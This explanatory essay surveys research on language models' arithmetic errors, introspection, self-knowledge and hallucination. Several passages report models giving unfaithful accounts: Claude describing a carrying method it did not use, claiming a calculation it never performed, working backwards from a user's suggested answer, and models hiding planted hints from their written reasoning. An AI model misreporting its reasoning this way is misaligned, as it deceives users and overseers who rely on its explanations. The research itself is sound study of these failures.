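Other answers were wrong only by Omni's conventions. One question asked how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 would have at 67 after saving $500 a month at 7% a year, compounded annually. Omni's answer was $1,009,919.76, while Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. The paper attributes Grok's answer to an error of about $48 in the growth of the original $40,000, which can't explain a difference of more than $46,000. The difference comes from when each year's $6,000 is deposited, which the question didn't specify. Grok's figure is exactly right if the money goes in at the start of the year, and Omni's is right if it goes in at the end.

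Herambourg and colleagues classified 33.4% of the mistakes as calculation errors and 34.7% as problems of precision or rounding. About 45% of all answers were wrong, so calculation errors affected roughly 15% of answers. Another quarter of the mistakes came from a wrong formula or assumption, which a calculator can't correct. The researchers don't report whether the chatbots ran code, so we can't tell from these results how much a calculator would have helped.

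## Whether a model can say how it got its answer

When a model answers without showing its working, a user can only ask how it got the answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the network had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

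The reply is partly right, because the network did use the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But nothing in the trace corresponds to the carry. The researchers also traced the sum within the longer conversation and found the same units active as in the bare sum, so the conversational wording had not made Claude switch to the school method. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the trace could have missed some carrying.

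The mismatch probably comes from training. Anthropic suggests that Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such a guide. Human texts about addition often describe carrying the 1, so a network that predicts text well will describe it too when someone asks about a sum. Training also rewards the right digits, whatever method produces them. Neither kind of learning involves comparing the explanation with the computation. Human raters in post-training can't easily compare them either, because they see only the text, and the schoolbook account looks like a good answer.

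### People also misreport their reasons

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts classic experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. For example, a diner who picks a dish because it comes first on the menu may sincerely say they chose it for its ingredients.

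Claude's reply is similarly fluent, plausible and wrong about the cause. A stranger could also have written it, since anyone who went to school can guess how someone might add 36 and 59. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions a family of theories that say people, too, learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

The comparison fails for deliberate procedures. A pupil who has just added two numbers on paper can usually report carrying a 1, because they did it knowingly, one step at a time. Claude misreported how it did this kind of addition. The pupil also learned to carry and to talk about carrying in the same lessons, whereas Claude learned to add and to explain addition from different training signals.

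Researchers can also check a model more directly than they can check a person. With access to the network, they can record all its activity and change any part of it, whereas psychologists have to infer hidden causes from behavioural experiments. Singh and colleagues therefore think it is realistic to ask for internal as well as behavioural evidence when someone claims that a model can introspect.

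### What would count as introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state. Two of them are that the description must be accurate and that it must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model's description of itself as a transformer may be accurate, but if the model learned the phrase in training, it would say the same thing whatever was inside it.

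The third condition is that the influence must stay inside the network. If a model infers that it is preoccupied with the sea because its earlier replies keep mentioning it, it is using evidence available to any reader. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is true, but the stimulation may have produced the word without the model first representing its own state. Lindsey does not demonstrate this last condition directly.

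Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is inaccurate. The account would still be doubtful even if Claude had carried the 1, because Claude would probably have given the same account after using any other method. Lindsey favours a definition of introspection from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that excludes accounts that are correct only by luck. On that definition, introspection must reveal internal states more reliably than any method that takes equally little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge.

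### Inserting a concept and asking about it

To test for a causal link, Lindsey put a known state into the network and asked the model about it, a technique called concept injection. Each concept is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a pattern of activity. To get the vector for a word $w$, he recorded the activity $h(w)$ just before the model answered "Tell me about $w$", then subtracted the average activity for other words:

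$$v_w = h(w) - \overline{h(w')}$$

He then added a multiple of this vector to one layer's activity while the model answered a different prompt:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_w$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the insertion. In the prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The word itself did not appear in the prompt. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an inserted thought and identify it correctly. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the word, so that the model could not infer the insertion from its own text.

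Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 random words, at the best insertion strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion, though that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

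Lindsey tested whether the insertion simply made the model more likely to say yes by inserting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered no. The number of yes answers did not rise. The model also still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, which suggests that it was not reporting a thought only as a way to mention the word.

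Most trials failed. At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing. With "ocean" inserted, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept took over the reply or the text became garbled. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the insertion.

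Even a successful reply may contain invented detail. In one example, Opus 4.1 described the inserted concept as "overly intense". Lindsey can verify that the model detected the insertion and identified the concept, but not that this description is accurate. He also cautions that insertion is an unnatural situation, that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and that the results do not address whether models have subjective experience.

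Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about an answer it has already given. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be a random, unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. But when he had inserted the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended. Inserting a different concept, or inserting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have this effect.

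So a later answer can draw, through attention, on activity from before the model's reply. In principle, Claude could have consulted its earlier work on 36 + 59 this way. But in the same experiment, after accepting "bread" as its own word, the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

### What are the models detecting?

Outside researchers can't inspect or alter the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so later studies used open ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study with contributors from Anthropic, repeated the test with 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B and also tested Qwen3-235B. With the original prompt, both models detected some of the insertions and gave no false alarms.

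The table compares Opus 4.1 with three versions of Gemma. The Gemma figures are for a fairly low insertion strength of 2. "Refusal removed" means the researchers suppressed the pattern of activity associated with declining requests.

| Model | Reports an insertion | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not stated | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
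| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | not stated | 42.3% |

The base model often reports insertions, but it does so just as often when there are none, so its reports don't show whether anything was inserted. Lindsey also found that none of the base models he tested reported real insertions at a rate above its false-alarm rate. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The ability was absent after the model had been trained to imitate good replies and appeared only after direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

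The jump after removing refusal suggests that ordinary post-training also teaches Gemma to deny having internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports related evidence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose token probabilities reflected insertions that its sampled replies denied. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces how Gemma detects an insertion. Some units in later layers promote "No" by default. An unusual pattern of activity excites units in earlier layers, and these suppress the "No" units, which lets the model answer yes. Naming the inserted concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. It is also less surprising than detection, because adding a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, *Emergent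 Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) goes further and argues that models detect an anomaly but can't identify its content.

Singh and colleagues asked whether detection even shows that a model distinguishes its internal state from its input. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activity" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so Singh and colleagues added trials that left the network unaltered but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept.

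Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of a fair number of detections with few false alarms. But both models often classified the obsessive prompts as inserted thoughts. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and chose "inserted thought" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-way test.

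This undermines the claim that these models recognise interference with their internal activity as interference. They may still detect something internal, since an obsessive prompt also changes the network's activity, and a system could register an unusual state without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues accept this point. Lindsey had himself suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and the circuit in Gemma looks like an anomaly detector. Detecting an anomaly, however, would not enable a model to report whether it had added two numbers by carrying.

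Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences with labels computed from the model's own activity, then had to label new sentences. The model's original success did not require introspective access to its internal states, because simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. When the researchers changed the labels to reflect an arbitrary pattern of activity, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always choosing the more common label.

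### Predicting its own behaviour

A model may also know things about its behaviour that an outsider can't easily learn. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second letter of their next word would be after "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

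Models did badly at this without extra training, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first and compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of question. If only the facts in the training data mattered, a model should not consistently predict itself better than the other model does.

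| Behaviour to predict | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether Llama gives in to hints or challenges | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own replies better than the other did, so the advantage doesn't come from one model being stronger overall. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without showing it how its answers to the hypothetical questions should change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, which suggests that it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

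Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its own reply and then works out the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why models failed to predict the length of a long reply or the main character of a story they would write, since neither reply fits into one forward pass. The self-advantage also disappeared in the last row of the table, which covers the kind of self-knowledge users would find more valuable.

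Simulation wouldn't help Claude explain its answer either. A model that simulates its answer to 36 + 59 can predict that the last digit will be 5 without any information about how it gets that digit. Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation for the self-advantage. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether the advantage comes from privileged access or from similarity.

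To separate the two, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigned to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, and calculated a second preference from the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. If a model can access its own sentence probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match the sentence probabilities of a very similar model, such as one with the same design trained from a different random starting point.

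The researchers found no such advantage. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but the researchers detected no further improvement when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result. The models judged grammar well by either method, so a failure to understand the questions can't explain the result. But agreement between a model's own two measures was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

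Song and colleagues' result is the strongest negative evidence because it compares closely related models, but it doesn't refute Binder and colleagues. Song and colleagues gave their models no practice in self-prediction, whereas Binder's models needed thousands of examples. A better test would combine the two methods by training a nearly identical model on the first model's behaviour and checking whether the first model still predicts itself better than the second model does.

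### Does written working show what drove the answer?

A chain of thought can help cause a model's answer, unlike an explanation the model gives afterwards. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Anthropic's traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku include examples of both faithful and unfaithful working. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the network's activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the trace showed no sign of one. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find steps that would lead there. This is a particular problem for a user who wants a second opinion, because the working looks like independent support for their guess.

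Tracing a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort, so researchers also use a quicker test. They add a cue to the question, then check whether it changes the answer and whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises two such studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models followed the pattern but generally justified their choices with other reasons. Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answers. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

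These results show that a model's written working often leaves out an important influence on its answer, but the steps it does include may still affect that answer. A model given a strong hint can reach the answer without reasoning at all. But when a model can do a long multiplication only by writing out the steps, some of the calculation must depend on the text.

The answer may still not follow from the written working, as when Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 reached correct products after faulty steps. Even faithful working leaves out what happens within each forward pass. The line "6 + 9 = 15" records a result that later steps can use, but not how the network obtained it.

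## How a model tells familiar facts from unfamiliar ones

A model may be able to tell whether it can answer a question correctly even if it can't explain how it gets the answer. Similarly, a person asked for the capital of Mongolia usually senses at once whether they know it, without understanding how their memory works. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested for a similar ability in Anthropic's early models, almost all of them base models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters.

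### Asking a model whether it knows

The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to (A). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, code and the missing last word of a passage. The 52B model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

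P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. On short answers, the models also judged better when they could see five of their own attempts. The worked examples suggest why this might help. Five attempts at 33 × 849 are all different, while three of the five attempts at 33 + 4 are 37. Disagreement among attempts suggests guessing, and any reader can see it in the text. A model can therefore estimate P(True) without consulting its memory of what it knows. It judges whether a statement is true, and has no explicit way to tell that it wrote the statement.

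Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of about 67%. They then added a small output unit and fine-tuned the whole model to predict these targets.

The 52B model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how well they separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks.

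| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred less well than discrimination. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the last-word questions, including those it could answer. It ranked the arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when its training also included arithmetic.

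A model may reach a high AUROC in arithmetic with little self-knowledge, because long numbers are hard for every model. To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models with the same design but different pre-training text. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions that only it got right, but the gap was just 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of the signal is specific to the model, but much of it probably reflects how hard a question is for models in general.

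P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52B model estimated an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

### A default towards declining

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal that a model doesn't know something. They asked Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

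They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into a large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. For each unit $j$, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names in each group that activate the unit. Some units in the middle layers separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, one unit responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

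To test whether these units affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the model answered, much as Lindsey inserted concepts into Claude. Strengthening the unknown-name unit made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the unit's signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name unit reduced refusals only slightly overall. In one case, though, it made Gemma invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a basketball player called Wilson Brown who doesn't exist.

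These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the layer's normal activity, and their effects were weaker in the two larger models. But the researchers found the units in the base model, and the same units controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals.

Anthropic's traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how that connection works. When a user asks Claude a question, some units that promote "I can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name activates other units that suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it answered that it had no record of him, because nothing suppressed the default units. When Claude only had to continue a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball".

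The researchers could also make Claude invent an answer in the chat by strengthening the known-answer units during the question about Batkin. Claude then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those units during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes used words that suggested uncertainty. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name units did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, and most effects required very strong interventions, so the traced circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

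### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher at Anthropic. Several known-answer units were active in the trace of the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer that question too. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default, and Claude then produced a plausible guess.

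The signal can work without the model checking whether it has stored the fact. A network can't use text that comes after the token it is processing, so in "Michael Jordan was born in the year" it processes the name before it reaches the words that specify the fact. A signal at the name can therefore record only that the name is familiar, or that the model has learned something about the person. The signal is still usually a good guide to whether the model has stored the fact, because training text that mentions a name often also contains facts about the person. People make the same inference when they recognise an actor's face, feel sure they know the name, and then can't recall it.

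The signal helps control whether the network uses its memory of a name, as well as indicating whether it has one. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name unit reduced this attention even for known names.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing the facts in four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Brzezinka trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's activity, to separate famous names from invented ones. Its AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. Two measures that needed no training, based on how concentrated the activity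 was, reached at least 0.95 and separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well, so the results don't depend on invented names looking odd.

The models' answers were much less reliable. Each model answered "Who is this?" five times for each famous athlete, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers.

| Model | All five answers right, strict grading | All five right, main facts only |
|---|---|---|
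| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard is somewhat harsh, because the grader could fail an answer that the length limit had cut off. Even under the easier standard, the smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but described only one in seven of them reliably. When it erred, it usually identified the person correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

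### Questions nobody can answer

Recognizing a name doesn't help a model when the question itself has no answer. "How old was the king when he died?" is unanswerable without knowing which king. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call this data uncertainty and distinguish it from model uncertainty, where the question has a definite answer but the particular model can't recall it or work it out. A model should ask the user for details in the first case and perhaps search the web or run a program in the second.

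In April 2026, they published a test of this distinction with more than 3,500 questions. The unanswerable ones included maths problems with a necessary number removed. The answerable ones were hard, such as olympiad problems and questions that normally require a web search, and the models had no tools. For each question, a model could give an answer or choose the label "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". "Model uncertain" was correct only if the question was answerable and the model had failed to answer it, so the correct labels differed from model to model.

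The researchers scored each label by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often the label is right when the model uses it) with recall $R$ (how many of the cases it should cover it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They adjusted precision so that the two groups of questions counted equally. A model that always output "model uncertain" would have 50% precision and 100% recall on that label, which gives an F1 of 67%, and its F1 on the other label would be zero. The table gives the F1 for each label as a percentage.

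| Model | Data uncertainty, knowledge | Model uncertainty, knowledge | Data uncertainty, reasoning | Model uncertainty, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

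On knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of the 18 models to score above 67% for model uncertainty, and only by less than a point. Accuracy didn't predict these scores. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most knowledge questions correctly but rarely reported that it lacked the knowledge to answer the rest.

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B never correctly attributed a failed olympiad problem to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to solve hard problems come to expect a solution and attribute the failure to the question when they can't find one. This can't be a general rule, because GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers and had the best score on this measure. Thinking also raised Qwen3-32B's score on knowledge questions from 55.2% to 65.0%.

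The models confused the two labels in both directions. One problem gave the amount of chocolate Marissa makes compared with Ruiz, but not the amount Ruiz makes. Some models introduced symbols for the missing amounts and then attributed their failure to find the values to their own limitations. Another question was about which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often labeled the question vague.

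Training can reduce this confusion. Ren and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 maths problems, some of them rewritten to be extremely hard or to leave out necessary information. A right answer or a right label scored 1, "model uncertain" on an ordinary problem scored 0, and any other response scored −1. In Qwen3-8B, the score for model uncertainty rose from 18.7% to 60.8% on reasoning questions and from 35.6% to 54.1% on knowledge questions, even though all the training was in maths. Accuracy did not fall. When the researchers trained the other model, Qwen3-4B, only on answerable problems, its score for spotting flawed reasoning questions fell from 68.6% to 21.4%.

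A model may also detect that a question is flawed and answer it anyway. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes evidence that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether the model will decline to answer.

### Training models to know what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to improve self-knowledge directly. They asked a model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether it knew the answer. The model therefore couldn't base its yes or no on an answer it had just written. The reward depended on both replies:

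| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the reward depended only on whether the two replies matched, a model could earn the full reward by answering every question wrongly and always saying it didn't know the answer.

Ordinary training methods handle a reward from two separate conversations poorly, so the researchers used an evolution strategy. It makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

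$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\hat{F}_i$ is the standardised score of copy $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

To measure self-knowledge, they compared how often a model said yes about questions it got right (the hit rate $H$) and about questions it got wrong (the false-alarm rate $A$):

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(A)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means a yes answer carries no information, and a $d'$ of 1 is moderate. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the accuracy and the other rates that Park and colleagues publish.

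| Model | Says yes when right | Says yes when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before training | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The training raised $d'$ to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five small open models. By this measure, a 3-billion-parameter model was then slightly better than commercial systems at telling which trivia questions it could answer, though it answered far fewer of them correctly. The commercial models had no such training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they could learn.

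The improvement carried over to a different kind of prompt, which simply allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline then matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%. Park and colleagues also report gains on other question sets and in other languages.

Their evidence for transfer to new facts is weaker. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B answers about fictional events, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of questions on which the model correctly said whether it knew the answer fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. Since it answered 51.1% of these questions correctly, a model that always said no would have been correct 48.9% of the time. If the published figures are right, the higher $d'$ depends on a few yes replies, and the trained model said no almost every time, which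 would be of little use to anyone asking about the new facts.

All these questions have short factual answers. Park and colleagues expect that a model needs a different skill to judge whether it can complete a long chain of reasoning, because the outcome of each step is hard to foresee. Their method may therefore not help a model predict that it will get a long multiplication wrong.

### How much of this information is usable

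The signals for unfamiliar names are strong enough to be useful, but users also need warning of wrong answers about familiar names. In 2023, as Brzezinka recounts, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a classifier could judge from a network's activity whether a statement was true, and researchers have trained probes to predict correctness since then. Orgad and colleagues later found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer, and that probes trained on one set of questions often fail on another.

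The results for predicting whether an answer is right are clearly weaker than those for familiarity. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a unit that is also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. Its activity just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. For Brzezinka's famous athletes, the best probe reached 0.93 in the 11B model, but results varied widely between models and grading standards, and one probe's score could be due to chance. Comparing five sampled answers for agreement in meaning scored up to 0.87 but took five times as much computation.

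A probe also shows only that a researcher with graded answers can extract the information. The model may make little use of it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names. The Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. They declined twice and hedged once, although their internal activity distinguished the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. The prompt may have discouraged declining, because it asked for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention that option.

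## Why models guess when they could say they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that language models guess instead of declining to answer because training and testing reward guessing. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and their first example is Adam Kalai's birthday. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

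Their argument first explains why base models produce falsehoods, and then why post-training fails to remove them.

### How pre-training leads to errors

A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", or by only repeating documents from error-free training text, but it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is what pre-training rewards. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and use this comparison to show that a model that fits the training text well should still make certain errors.

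Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judge sees an even mix of statements from the training text, which the proof assumes are all valid, and errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If it misjudges a share $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of the mix, the share of errors in its own writing satisfies

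$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

So a model that misjudges 10% of the mix will write errors at least 20% of the time, minus two corrections. The first correction is small when errors greatly outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model's own statements pass the threshold and how often those in the training text do. Pre-training tends to make this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

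The bound holds because each kind of misjudgement implies errors in what the model writes. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold, and most of those are errors.

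Some facts are hard to judge because they follow no pattern; knowing a million birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. To estimate how many such facts a model has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts in a sample that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model may still get them right.

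The formal guarantee is weaker on small samples, because it subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. This takes about 12 percentage points off the 20% with a million examples, but only about 1.5 with 100 million.

Arithmetic is different because sums do follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors, such as miscounting letters, to a poor model rather than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Errors in long sums seem to be of the same kind, since writing out the steps helps with both tasks.

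This part of the argument doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else, although it would be a poor model of its training text.

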